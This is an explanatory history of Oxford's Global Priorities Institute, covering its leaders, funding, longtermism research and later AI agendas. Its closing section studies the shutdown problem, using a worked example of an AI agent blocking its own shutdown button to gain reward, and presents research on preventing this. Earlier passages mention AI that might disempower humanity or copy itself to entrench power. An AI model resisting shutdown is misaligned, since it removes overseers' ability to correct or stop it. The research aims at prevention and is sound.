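# The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford: Its Leaders, Research and Closure, 2017–2025

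## Founding and leadership under Hilary Greaves, 2017–2022

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford where philosophers and economists, and later psychologists, studied how to do the most good with limited resources. It opened in 2018 under the philosopher Hilary Greaves and closed at the end of July 2025. According to *History of GPI*, the institute's page marking its closure, the researchers meant "good" in an impartial sense. Roughly, this means that a benefit counts the same whoever receives it.

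In its 2018–19 annual report, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) asked how someone with a fixed amount of resources should use them if they want to do as much good as possible. GPI used the term "global priorities research" for research into the issues that arise in answering this question. The resources may belong to a private donor, a foundation or a government.

The question gets harder when the options differ in kind. People often compare saving one life from malaria today with averting a pandemic centuries from now. In *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world* (Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris, 2017), a podcast interview, the philosopher who was then setting GPI up objected that this comparison counts the distant effects of averting the pandemic but only the immediate effect of saving the life. A child who survives malaria may go on to have children, and the population may be permanently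 larger. Or, if the child had died, the parents might have had another, in which case the long-run difference could be small. Until somebody has thought through these effects, the two options are not being compared on the same basis.

GPI grew out of effective altruism, a philosophy and social movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of benefiting others. This is roughly the definition in *Foundational Issues in Effective Altruism (October 2017 Version)* (2017), GPI's outline of a course Greaves taught to Oxford undergraduates. Several of the movement's founders were academics, but Hutchinson said they had mostly pursued it outside their academic hours. GPI was to be the beginnings of the movement's academic wing. Hutchinson wanted to ask how exactly people would do the most good if they tried, and to leave behind the question of whether they should try.

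Hutchinson also made a strategic argument for working inside a university, based on two historical cases. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology drew press attention in the 1970s before much of the science existed, and their advocates were dismissive of researchers in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. Neoliberal economists, by contrast, built up a base in universities and came to dominate their discipline. The two cases are weak evidence because they were chosen for their outcomes, and Hutchinson offered the second only as her impression. But the argument does explain why GPI accepted the drawbacks of working inside a university.

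### From project to institute

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the movement, did the groundwork. In late 2016, its *Fundraising for 2017* described plans for an "Oxford Institute for Effective Altruism" to launch in October 2017. Hutchinson would set it up and Greaves would lead the research.

The founders first dropped "effective altruism" from the institute's name. Hutchinson explained that people tend to associate the term with advice to individuals, and the founders wanted to address governments and intergovernmental bodies too. Words such as "welfare" already had settled academic meanings. The name also had to last a hundred years, because an institute at an ancient university could not rename itself after a few years, as a young movement might.

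The October date then slipped, which is why Greaves's directorship begins a year before the institute does. In December 2017 she was already Director, and William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, was a researcher. But the university still treated the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) as part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and FHI was Greaves's official employer. GPI became independent in January 2018, which it gave as its official start date in an update that November. The University of Oxford's public notice, *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018), followed on 6 April.

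An Oxford research centre has to belong to a faculty, and GPI belonged to Philosophy. This made it awkward to hire economists, who wanted to be in the Department of Economics. A job in the wrong department can count against a young academic for years. GPI's later job description for a *Senior Research Fellow in Economics* shows how it worked around this. The post was formally in the Faculty of Philosophy, but GPI offered it in partnership with Economics, and the fellow would become an associate member of that department with desk space in its building.

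That post ran for four years, as did the two philosophy fellowships that the Global Priorities Institute advertised in December 2017. The length followed from Oxford's rules, which let GPI hire someone only if it already had the money for the whole contract. A permanent post needed an endowment large enough to pay the salary from interest, about £5 million per person. GPI said it hoped to renew the contracts of people who fitted well. Fellows had no teaching duties and had to spend at least half their time on GPI's research agenda. They could use the rest as they chose, partly so that they could write papers suited to leading journals and protect their careers.

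### The founding gifts

Hutchinson had applied for academic grants early on and won only small ones, so the institute depended on donors. The University of Oxford named three donors when it announced the institute's opening. Luke Ding, a financier, committed over £1 million, which secured several core posts, including those of Greaves, MacAskill and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. Shamil Chandaria, an investor trained in economics and philosophy, committed £1 million towards the institute's long-term stability. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave over £2 million.

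Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Global Priorities Institute*, gives a more exact figure for that last gift of £2,410,953 over five years, awarded in February 2018. The two figures do not conflict, because Open Philanthropy added money in August 2019 and included it in the amount on the page, without stating how much was new. The grant was to pay for three early-career research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visiting researchers and seminars.

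By the time of its 2018–19 report, GPI counted £2.5 million from Open Philanthropy and £3 million from other private donors. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3,298,715 so that GPI could hire more early-career fellows. Hutchinson had reasons to prefer donors from the movement, because they asked questions that improved the plan, whereas a conventional funder could take a year to pay and might reject an application without comment. The drawback was that a few donors with similar outlooks were paying for contracts that all had end dates.

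### Greaves and what she set out to build

Greaves studied physics and philosophy as an undergraduate at Oxford and received her doctorate from Rutgers University in 2008 with a thesis on the symmetries of spacetime. Her early research was on quantum mechanics. The standard theory has one rule for how a system behaves when it isn't being measured and another for when it is, even though a measurement is just another physical interaction. The Many Worlds interpretation drops the measurement rule. On this view, the world splits when a measurement takes place, and each possible outcome happens on some branch.

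But if outcomes A and B are both certain to happen somewhere in the multiverse, it seems wrong to say that A has a chance of one half. In *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Greaves argued that physics strictly requires only that it be rational to give a weight of one half to what follows on the branches where A happens. She said a suitable measure over the branches can supply that weight, provided it enters decision theory (the theory of rational choice) in the right way.

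She later used the same tools in published work on the rational updating of beliefs and then, in ethics, on population size, discounting the future, and how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. After some years of writing articles in the philosophy of physics, each leading to the next, she felt that she was ticking the boxes of an academic career, and she chose to return to the questions about how to act that had first drawn her to philosophy.

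An argument she was working on in 2017 illustrates her method. Critics say that effective altruists look only at what individuals should do, and so miss what only groups can achieve. For instance, one shopper who gives up chicken seems to save no chickens. But suppose a supermarket orders 50 more birds each time it has sold 50. A shopper who doesn't know where in the cycle she is has a 1 in 50 chance of changing the number ordered by 50, and otherwise makes no difference. The expected difference is one chicken per purchase, the same as if the shop replaced each bird singly. So an individual can see the point of joining in without treating the group as the agent. The calculation relies on the shopper not knowing her place in the cycle, and Hutchinson acknowledged that many people find it hard to act on such a small chance.

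As Director, Greaves described a world in which people routinely set global priorities by using evidence and reason to work out what will do the most good. GPI's role was to do the foundational research and get other academics to do it too. The November 2018 update mentions founding an academic field. Hutchinson expected to add two or three researchers a year and then help start centres at other universities, which she thought more sensible than building one very large institute.

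### Who held which post

| Person | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Hilary Greaves | Director | 2017–2022 |
| Michelle Hutchinson | Operations | In post by December 2017; leave planned for March–September 2018 |
| Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan | Assistant Director (Economics) | 2018–2022 |
| Andreas Mogensen | Assistant Director (Philosophy) | From 2019 |
| Andreas Mogensen | Director for External Academic Engagement (Philosophy) | In post June 2022 |
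| Christian Tarsney | Assistant Director (Philosophy) | In post June 2022 |
| Sven Herrmann | Head of Research Operations | In post June 2022 |
| William MacAskill | Chair of the Advisory Board | In post June 2022 |

The June 2022 entries come from a copy of a web archive's 23 June 2022 snapshot of the Global Priorities Institute's *Our team* page. The page conflicts with Mogensen's University of Oxford faculty profile, *Andreas Mogensen*, which lists him as Assistant Director (Philosophy) from 2019 "to present". However, the profile includes no dated publication later than 2021, so "present" probably means about that year. Most likely, Mogensen held the post from 2019 and Tarsney had taken it over by June 2022, but the exact date of the change is unclear.

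The record on operations is also patchy. GPI advertised for someone to cover Hutchinson's maternity leave in 2018, and that autumn it sought a Head of Research Operations on a four-year contract, who would report to Greaves and handle strategy, communications, finances and fundraising. Hutchinson went on to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had interviewed her on its podcast. The team pages don't give Herrmann's starting date, but he stayed a long time, and GPI still listed him in the post in early 2025.

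MacAskill, who was also a Senior Research Fellow, chaired a board of ten advisers. Its members included the philosophers Peter Singer and Onora O'Neill, the Harvard economist Michael Kremer, and Luke Muehlhauser, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, one of GPI's main funders.

### Growth, fellowships and lectures

GPI hired its first postdoctoral researchers by the end of 2018. Its main theme became longtermism, the view that influencing the very long-run future is a central moral priority. In its 2020–21 update, GPI reported 15 full-time researchers, up from three at the start of 2018. This was an increase of about three a year, the top of Hutchinson's range.

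Economics at GPI lagged behind philosophy, which GPI attributed in 2018 to its founders being philosophers. In 2018–19, every member of its research team with a doctorate was a philosopher. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, an economist, was already Assistant Director, but he also held a fellowship at Nuffield College, which may be why he was not counted. The first two full-time postdoctoral economists, Loren Fryxell and Benjamin Tereick, arrived in autumn 2020. In June 2022, the team page listed seven people under philosophy and five under economics, and three of those five had not yet started a doctorate.

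GPI put much of its effort into people who did not work there. Its first summer programme for early-career researchers ran in 2018. In 2019, 14 participants came for up to about eight weeks. Each worked with a GPI researcher on a project, often unconnected with their earlier work, and then presented the results at a conference. The 2021 programme lasted four weeks and had 26 participants. The Parfit and Atkinson scholarships, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson, brought doctoral students in philosophy and economics to Oxford. GPI also took on predoctoral fellows in economics, and Greaves's *Global Priorities Institute Annual Report 2018-19* included a call for applications by 24 January 2020. Over the institute's life, alumni of the predoctoral programme went on to places including Stanford, Chicago, MIT and the London School of Economics.

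Two annual lectures shared their names with the scholarships. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, later one of GPI's advisers, gave the first Atkinson lecture for the launch in 2018, and GPI invited the philosopher Lara Buchak to give the first Parfit lecture in early 2019. The lectures moved online in 2020–21, when Chad Jones of Stanford and H. Orri Stefánsson of Stockholm University gave them. GPI also held three workshops online that academic year, which drew 61 economists and 118 philosophers from outside the institute. It found that meeting online made it easier and cheaper for people to take part.

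GPI acknowledged that it was hard to say how much this work had achieved. It had no agreed quantitative measures of progress beyond crude ones such as the number of papers, and its project to design better ones stopped when the Research Manager resigned. In the same update, GPI worried that its research might become too "ivory-tower" for people making practical decisions about giving, and described its staff as heavily white and male. It had set targets for women's participation in its workshops and visitor programmes, and met most of them. In 2021 GPI moved into Trajan House, where it again shared a building with FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

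*Hilary Greaves' home page* dates her term as Director to 2017–2022 and gives no reason for its ending. She was still Director in the snapshot of 23 June 2022, so she stepped down later that year. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan took over as Acting Director, and Greaves stayed connected to GPI as a Senior Research Affiliate. She remained a professor at Oxford, spent 2022–23 as a visiting professor at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, and wrote that she had lately been thinking about theories of the good and about artificial intelligence.

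## The longtermism research programme, 2018–2022

GPI's researchers settled on longtermism as their first focus by the end of 2018, within a year of the institute's opening. In 2018–19 every researcher had at least one project centrally related to longtermism, and most of the 13 working papers GPI produced were centrally related to it too. GPI described this work as a group enterprise, and a high proportion of the papers had more than one author, which is not the norm in philosophy.

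*A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves et al., 2019) divided the work into two parts. The part on longtermism covered whether the view is true, whether humanity's continued existence is good on balance, how to reduce catastrophic risks, and how one generation can make plans that later ones will keep. The other part covered problems that face anyone setting priorities, whether or not they care about the far future, such as whether a donor should spread money over several causes and how altruists with different values should coordinate.

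The 2020 version, *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, 2020), kept this structure and presented its entries as broad themes in which researchers still had to find the fruitful questions. Economic growth and long-range forecasting became separate longtermist themes. Animal welfare went into an appendix of topics that GPI lacked the capacity to pursue, although GPI thought work on animals might offer some of the most cost-effective ways of doing good.

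In that agenda the Global Priorities Institute also distinguished longtermism from a more general approach to evaluating actions. The approach is to count all of an action's effects, direct or indirect, and to give them the same weight wherever and whenever they occur. Economists would call the equal weighting over time a zero rate of pure time preference. Longtermism is the conclusion that some available actions are better than others mainly because of their effects on the very long-term future. Someone can accept the approach and reject longtermism, for instance because they think nobody can predict such effects. Much of the disagreement within GPI was of this kind.

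### The case for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill gave the main defence of strong longtermism in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. In the first version, from September 2019, they claimed that in a wide class of decisions the best option belongs to a fairly small group with the best expected effects on the very long run, so a decision maker could often ignore what happens sooner. In the revised version, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defended the claim only for the most important decisions people face today. By this they meant a society or a person deciding how to spend money on any cause, and a person choosing a career. The Global Priorities Institute (2021) announced the new definition along with new sections on two objections, one about ignorance of the future and one about tiny probabilities.

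Greaves and MacAskill's first thesis, which concerns value, is that every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They take the far future to begin at some surprisingly distant date, such as 100 years from now. They measure benefits relative to wasting the money, and mostly by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

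Setting aside options that do net harm in the near future, both parts of the thesis follow from the ratio of the largest available far-future benefit to the largest available near-future benefit. Suppose the first is 1,000 units and the second is 1. An option within 10 per cent of the best overall must be worth at least 900. At most 1 unit can come from the near future, so at least 899 must come from the far future. The argument still needs two premises to show that the ratio is that lopsided.

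The first premise is that the future is very large. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species might, then at 10 billion lives per century there are 10¹⁴ lives to come. Thornley, in *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism*, reached the same figure from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years in which Earth stays habitable. Settling the Solar System would give 10²⁷ lives, and a Milky Way full of digital people 10⁴⁵. Outcomes this large dominate the expected number of future lives even if they are considered very unlikely. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way alone adds 10³² lives. Greaves and MacAskill took 10²⁴ as their main estimate and repeated their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest figure excludes space settlement and digital minds.

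The second premise is that people can affect this future predictably. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the predictable effects of many actions fade over time. They reply that the world may soon enter one of several states that would each last a very long time, and that people can now change how likely each one is. Extinction and survival are two such states. Artificial intelligence might create others, if a system far more capable than humans, or a dictator who controlled one, fixed civilisation's values for as long as it lasted.

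The AI case matters because it avoids a dispute in population ethics. On some views, it is no loss if happy people never come to exist, so extinction is less bad than the first calculations imply. But in the AI scenarios, vast numbers of people may exist either way, and the outcomes differ in how well those people live.

The second thesis, about what people ought to do, needs a separate argument because many moral theories permit people to do less than the best. Greaves and MacAskill propose that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint forbids it, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. They compare this to wartime, when people plausibly lose their ordinary freedom to consume luxuries or avoid danger. The principle would not require anyone to commit an atrocity for the sake of the future, because a serious moral constraint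 forbids it.

Mogensen had already rejected this principle in a 2019 working paper, *Staking Our Future*. The difficulty is that policies with long-run effects also change who is born. People born centuries from now cannot complain that a different policy would have been better for them, because they would not have existed under it. Greaves and MacAskill answered that the same is true of climate policy, where most of the expected damage falls on people not yet born, yet governments clearly ought to act on climate change. This is a strong reply to the view that only such complaints matter, but it does not show that benefits to future people weigh as much as the second thesis requires.

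### Bednets and pandemics

For a near-term benchmark, Greaves and MacAskill chose insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000. That is 0.025 lives per $100.

They compared this with pandemic prevention, starting from a 1 in 22,000 risk that a pandemic causes human extinction in the next 100 years. Spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that risk by at least a hundredth of its size, or about 1 in 2.2 million. $100 is one part in 2.5 billion of that spending, so it buys a reduction of about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶. In expectation, this would save roughly 200 million lives if there are 10²⁴ future lives, but only 0.02 if there are 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the bednets save.

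| Use of $100 | Expected lives if the future holds 10²⁴ | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the lowest estimate, only AI safety saves more lives per dollar than bednets, and its figure has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assumed a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion, carefully spent, would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. If both figures were 0.001%, $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.001 lives on the lowest estimate, fewer than the same amount spent on bednets. They judge that combination unreasonable but have no measurement to settle the question. They list the cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest points in their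 case.

Greaves and MacAskill deliberately left the long-run effects of bednets out of the table, which also seems open to Hutchinson's complaint about lopsided comparisons. But if bednets turned out to have enormous long-run benefits, they would be another option whose value lies mostly in the far future, and strong longtermism would still be true. The comparison can therefore support the thesis without implying that donors should stop buying bednets.

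The case for longtermism fails if the rate of pure time preference is positive. At 1% a year, a life 1,000 years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% agreed with a zero rate.

### Objections from GPI's own staff

These sums count lives over a very long period, so they hold only if a difference made now lasts. Tarsney (2022) questioned this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, noting that expert political and economic forecasts often do little better than chance, that accuracy falls over longer periods, and that it is hard to find anyone who predicted the effects of their choices even centuries ahead.

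Tarsney turned the worry into a model. A funder has $1 million. Spent on public health in poor countries, it yields 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health). Spent on pandemic research, it raises by a small amount *p* the probability that civilisation still exists in a thousand years. After that, events that cancel the difference occur at a constant yearly rate *r*. A later catastrophe would cancel it, because the rescued civilisation would be gone anyway. So would the evolution of another intelligent species, because the empty world would have filled up again. In simplified form, the expected value of the research is

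*p* × ∫ *V*(*t*) e^(−*rt*) d*t*

where *V*(*t*) is the yearly value of civilisation at time *t*, and e^(−*rt*) is the probability that nothing has cancelled the difference by then. Tarsney set *p* at only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He supposed that humanity could improve its chance of survival by one percentage point if it did nothing else for a thousand years, and he credited the $1 million with its share of that labour.

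If civilisation spreads through space, *V* grows roughly with the cube of time, like the volume of an expanding sphere. The research then beats public health as long as *r* is below about 0.000135 per year, which Tarsney thought was towards the high end of plausible rates. If civilisation stays on Earth at a constant size, the integral is roughly *V*/*r*, and *r* must be below about 0.000000012. Thornley noted in *Summary: The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that an Earth-bound civilisation probably faces more risk than that. But the break-even rate rises in proportion to *p* and *V*, so raising *p* to one in ten billion and *V* a hundredfold lifts it to about 0.006.

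The best reply to Tarsney's challenge, which he gives in his own paper, is that the funder does not know which model is right. Suppose she gives the space model a probability of 1 in 1,000. If that model is right, she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is no higher than one in a million, and a one in a million chance that civilisation captures most of the energy of its stars. The research is then worth over 100 billion times as much as public health. If those probabilities are independent, the scenario that accounts for this value has a probability of about one in a trillion. Tarsney concluded that longtermism survives for people who maximise expected value and don't mind relying on such small probabilities, but that the case is less clear for others.

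A related objection is that people may be unaware of what matters most. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and overlooked the value of hastening science. They reply that it is still rational for people to judge the options they know of by the evidence they have. The Global Priorities Institute also planned to study the problem empirically. Its priorities for 2022 included a project on long-run forecasting, with a list of questions relevant to longtermism.

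Tarsney kept *r* constant partly to make the case for longtermism harder to establish. David Thorstad, who joined GPI as a postdoc in autumn 2020, took the point about continuing risk much further in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). He argued that high existential risk, which people who want to prioritise it often stress, also shortens the future they are trying to save.

If each century is worth *v* when humanity survives it, and each carries the same risk *r* of extinction, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. When *r* is 20%, that equals the value of only four centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without changing later risks, adds exactly *fv*, so even eliminating this century's risk adds only one century's worth of value. A cut of one percentage point is worth a full century if the risk is 1% per century, but a twentieth of a century if the risk is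 20%. With a 20% risk and 10 billion lives per century, $100 spent on pandemic prevention would save about 0.00001 lives on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, far fewer than $100 spent on bednets.

Defenders can reply that risk is high now but will fall, which philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk dropped to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 more centuries if it survived this one, long enough for the 10¹⁴ lives of the lowest estimate. Thorstad found the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids but would offer less protection from engineered pathogens or hostile AI, and new technology may bring risks that nobody has yet imagined.

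Still, even a 1% chance that the hypothesis is true adds roughly 100 centuries to the expected future, compared with four centuries without it. So it matters a great deal how improbable the hypothesis is. Thorstad later explained on an effective altruism forum that he had not estimated its probability because his arguments did not support a specific number. This is fair academic practice, but it leaves the expected-value reply unanswered for anyone who finds the hypothesis even slightly plausible.

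Tarsney's critics and Thorstad's can therefore both appeal to a small probability of enormous value. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate why this is troubling with a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but someone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always recommends such gambles when the prize is large enough.

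Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy and Teruji Thomas of GPI showed how hard it is to avoid. They begin with the certain thousand and replace it with a gamble that has a prize ten times as large but a probability of success 1% lower in relative terms. This looks like an improvement. After about 2,750 such trades, the probability falls to one in a trillion. If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" carries over from step to step, the last gamble is better than the certain thousand. To reject that conclusion, one must either deny that "better than" carries over or accept that at some step no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability.

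Hayden Wilkinson, a GPI postdoc from August 2021, accepted the gamble in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022). He argued that people who refuse it must sometimes let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. Greaves and MacAskill also replied, more modestly, that the probabilities in their case may not be so tiny. On their figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and people wear cycle helmets to guard against smaller risks. This reply is much weaker for individuals, because a $10,000 donation has only about a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting a catastrophe, and few everyday decisions depend on odds that small.

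### Growth and risk

In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson suspected that denying longtermism on moral grounds has worse implications than accepting it, and that sceptics would do better to appeal to descriptive facts. Some of those facts are economic, including whether growth makes humanity safer. *Existential Risk and Growth*, by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, addresses this question. The Global Priorities Institute lists it as a 2024 working paper, but Aschenbrenner wrote the first version alone in 2020.

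In their model, technology raises consumption and can also raise or lower the hazard rate, the risk of an existential catastrophe per period. Society can give up some consumption to reduce this rate. Extra consumption adds less to welfare as people get richer, while a catastrophe destroys all future welfare.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that faster technological progress may raise the annual risk of a catastrophe in the short run but typically lowers the probability that one ever happens. One reason is that society spends less time at each dangerous stage. If a stage carries a risk of 0.1% a year, passing through it in 10 years instead of 20 cuts the total risk from about 2% to about 1%. The other reason is that a richer society has more to lose from a catastrophe and gains less from extra consumption, so it gives up more for safety. Under broad conditions and with the best policy, the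 annual risk first rises and then falls as technology advances. If technology stagnates and the annual risk stays constant, a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain.

This gives the time of perils hypothesis a mechanism that Thorstad's constant-risk calculation leaves out. But the result can fail if governments don't buy safety as they get richer. It can also fail if the danger lies in the act of inventing something, because faster progress then doesn't reduce the number of dangerous steps.

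Trammell also studied when donors should give. He found that when funders of the same cause differ in patience, the patient ones often do best to invest everything for long periods before spending any. Greaves and MacAskill had suggested such saving as a fallback in case no current project was good enough for the far future.

### *Essays on Longtermism*

GPI had begun to gather these arguments in a book while the debate continued. By late 2021 Oxford University Press had accepted the proposal, and authors had committed to 33 chapters, 29 of them from outside the institute. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) has 30 chapters and an introduction, runs to 608 pages and is free to read. The contributors include supporters and critics of longtermism from philosophy, economics, psychology, law and other fields. They ask whether longtermism is true, whether anyone can predict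 or control the far future, what priorities would follow, and how institutions would have to change.

Greaves and MacAskill's paper opens the argument, and the same part of the book includes Charlotte Unruh's case against a moral duty to make the future go best. Other chapters are about how widely the view applies. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023), Greaves and Tarsney observed that the standard case covers only a few risks and a few kinds of decision, at today's levels of spending, and asked how much further it extends. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argued that standard population models do not make reducing extinction risk uniquely cost-effective. In *Summary thread* (2025), Shakked Noy reported that he and Ilan Noy think mainstream economics has produced little useful longtermist research and will not produce much in the foreseeable future.

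Thorstad, one of the book's three editors, had written several of the sharpest criticisms of longtermism while GPI employed him. GPI circulated some of them in its working paper series, alongside the papers he was criticising. On this evidence, GPI's leaders treated longtermism as a hypothesis to test and did not require staff to believe it. Staff had less freedom to choose their subject, because GPI's early focus was so narrow that everyone worked on longtermism. Tarsney's model and Thorstad's calculation also both rest on the assumption that the aim is to do the most good, impartially measured.

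The critics also helped with GPI's aim of getting other academics to discuss its questions. Thorstad said that the most common reason leading journals rejected his critical papers was that editors or referees thought the views he criticised were too poor to deserve a reply.

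## New directors and the turn towards AI, 2022–2024

After Greaves stepped down in 2022, Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan ran GPI as Acting Director into 2023. He was the first economist to lead it and had a doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania. He later joined Open Philanthropy to lead its research on which causes to prioritise.

His successor, Eva Vivalt, also an economist, took leave from the University of Toronto to become Director. She appears to have taken over in early 2023, though the exact month is uncertain. On 1 December 2024 she wrote that she had arrived "almost two years ago", and early 2023 also fits O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's dates.

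Vivalt set out five aims in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. The first, more research on decisions under uncertainty, grew out of her own work. In the early 2010s she had compiled estimates of the effects of bednets, deworming drugs and cash transfers, hoping to find out which did most for a given outcome, but the results varied too much to tell. If effects are so hard to predict in global development, where there are many studies, they are probably harder to predict elsewhere. GPI already worked on decisions under uncertainty and continued to do so.

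Vivalt's second aim was more empirical research, because GPI's economists had mostly done theory. Some empirical work followed. In 2024 Mattie Toma, who was visiting from Warwick Business School when Vivalt wrote her plans, published a paper with a co-author on how sensitive policymakers are to a programme's impact. Vivalt published on how officials use evidence, though she had worked on that before she came to Oxford.

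The third aim was a wider network of economists. By late 2024 Vivalt was describing economics and psychology at GPI as "stubs", with most of the work it supported taking place at other universities. GPI supported this work with ideas, meetings and discussion rather than money. Vivalt thought this arrangement suited academia, where faculty are spread across many institutions and postdocs eventually leave. But it also kept the economics team in Oxford small, although she had come intending to develop that side of the institute.

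GPI also aimed to mentor students and early-career researchers, with mixed results. It did not run its summer fellowship in 2024. Vivalt explained that the fellowship took up a lot of researchers' time at one point in the year, and that most of its achievements came from its best few participants. GPI could therefore run it less often and keep most of the benefit.

The remaining aim, to expand into new fields and topics, changed GPI most. Vivalt said GPI was trying to enter psychology and that its philosophers and economists might have something useful to add on AI.

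### The 2024 agendas

The change took time, and longtermism was still one of the two themes of the Global Priorities Institute's *12th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* in June 2023. On 29 November 2024, the institute replaced its joint agenda for philosophy and economics with separate agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology (Global Priorities Institute, 2024).

The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) has sections on the long-term future, on minds and wellbeing, on AI, and on general problems of setting priorities. GPI's philosophers called AI a new focus area and argued that it deserves attention on many moral views, including those that give the far future little weight. GPI could therefore study AI without first settling the dispute over longtermism.

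The agenda divides the dangers of AI into three kinds. AI systems might themselves kill or disempower humanity. People might use AI to do great harm, as when a dictator entrenches his power or terrorists design a pathogen. AI might also make other catastrophes more likely, for instance by spreading misinformation. The agenda also covers "lock-in", where some feature of society persists for an extremely long time. An AI system could cause this because it might outlast any human ruler by copying itself to new hardware.

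The Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) treated the control of AI partly as a principal-agent problem, the kind an employer has when a worker knows more than the employer and wants something different. It asked whether economists' tools for designing contracts and monitoring could make AI systems truthful, and how governments should regulate a technology whose risks may become clear only once people use it.

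The Global Priorities Institute's *Psychology and Behavioral Science Research Agenda* (2024) includes questions about how AI researchers think about the dangers of their work, which biases might undermine efforts to make AI safe, and whether the public believes that digital beings could be sentient. One reader of the announcement objected that decisions about dangerous technologies depend mostly on institutions and politics, and that psychology could be only a small part of studying those decisions. Lucius Caviola, a GPI psychologist, agreed that institutions matter but replied that people's beliefs and values shape how they act within them.

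Another reader asked why GPI was broadening its scope. Vivalt answered that it had made a few hires in AI and psychology, and that these researchers had helped to develop the agendas. She added that the agendas were mainly for researchers elsewhere, and that writing them for GPI's own use would have taken much less effort. The intended readership isn't very clear from the agendas themselves, since those for economics and psychology both open by describing the priorities of GPI's own teams. But her account of the hires fits the dates. For example, the University of Oxford lists Elliott Thornley as a GPI postdoctoral fellow from 2023, and he was working on AI well before the agendas appeared.

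### Why an AI agent might resist shutdown

Thornley worked on the shutdown problem, which is how to design an AI agent that pursues goals competently but doesn't resist being turned off. Suppose an agent collects coins. It has a 50% chance of being shut down early, with 2 coins, and a 50% chance of running until late, with 10. It can spend one coin to block the shutdown button, which raises its chance of running until late to 90%. Its expected total is 6 coins if it leaves the button alone and 8.2 if it blocks it. An agent that maximises expected coins will therefore block the button, even if it has no fear of death.

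In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proved a general result of this kind. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that it applies to agents that meet several standard conditions of rational choice and don't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed, it will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. If it prefers what it expects to happen if the button is pressed, it will reliably press it.

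The theorem also assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley proposed dropping this assumption. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) recommended training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. The agent would prefer 3 coins to 2 if both trajectories end at noon, but would have no preference between a trajectory that ends at noon and one that ends at midnight.

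This lack of preference is not a tie. If 2 coins by noon and 3 coins by noon both tied with 10 by midnight, they would tie with each other, but the agent prefers 3. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random.

Thornley then proved that, with some further conditions, such an agent ignores the probabilities of the different lengths. It chooses option *X* over option *Y* when

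∑ *u*(*X* | *l*) > ∑ *u*(*Y* | *l*)

where the sum runs over the possible lengths *l*, and *u*(*X* | *l*) is the expected utility of *X* if the trajectory has that length. The rule applies when both options leave the same lengths possible. In the coin example it reverses the decision.

| Option | Coins if shut down early | Coins if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Ordinary expected value | Sum over lengths |
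|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 2 | 10 | 50% | 6 | 12 |
| Block the button | 1 | 9 | 90% | 8.2 | 10 |

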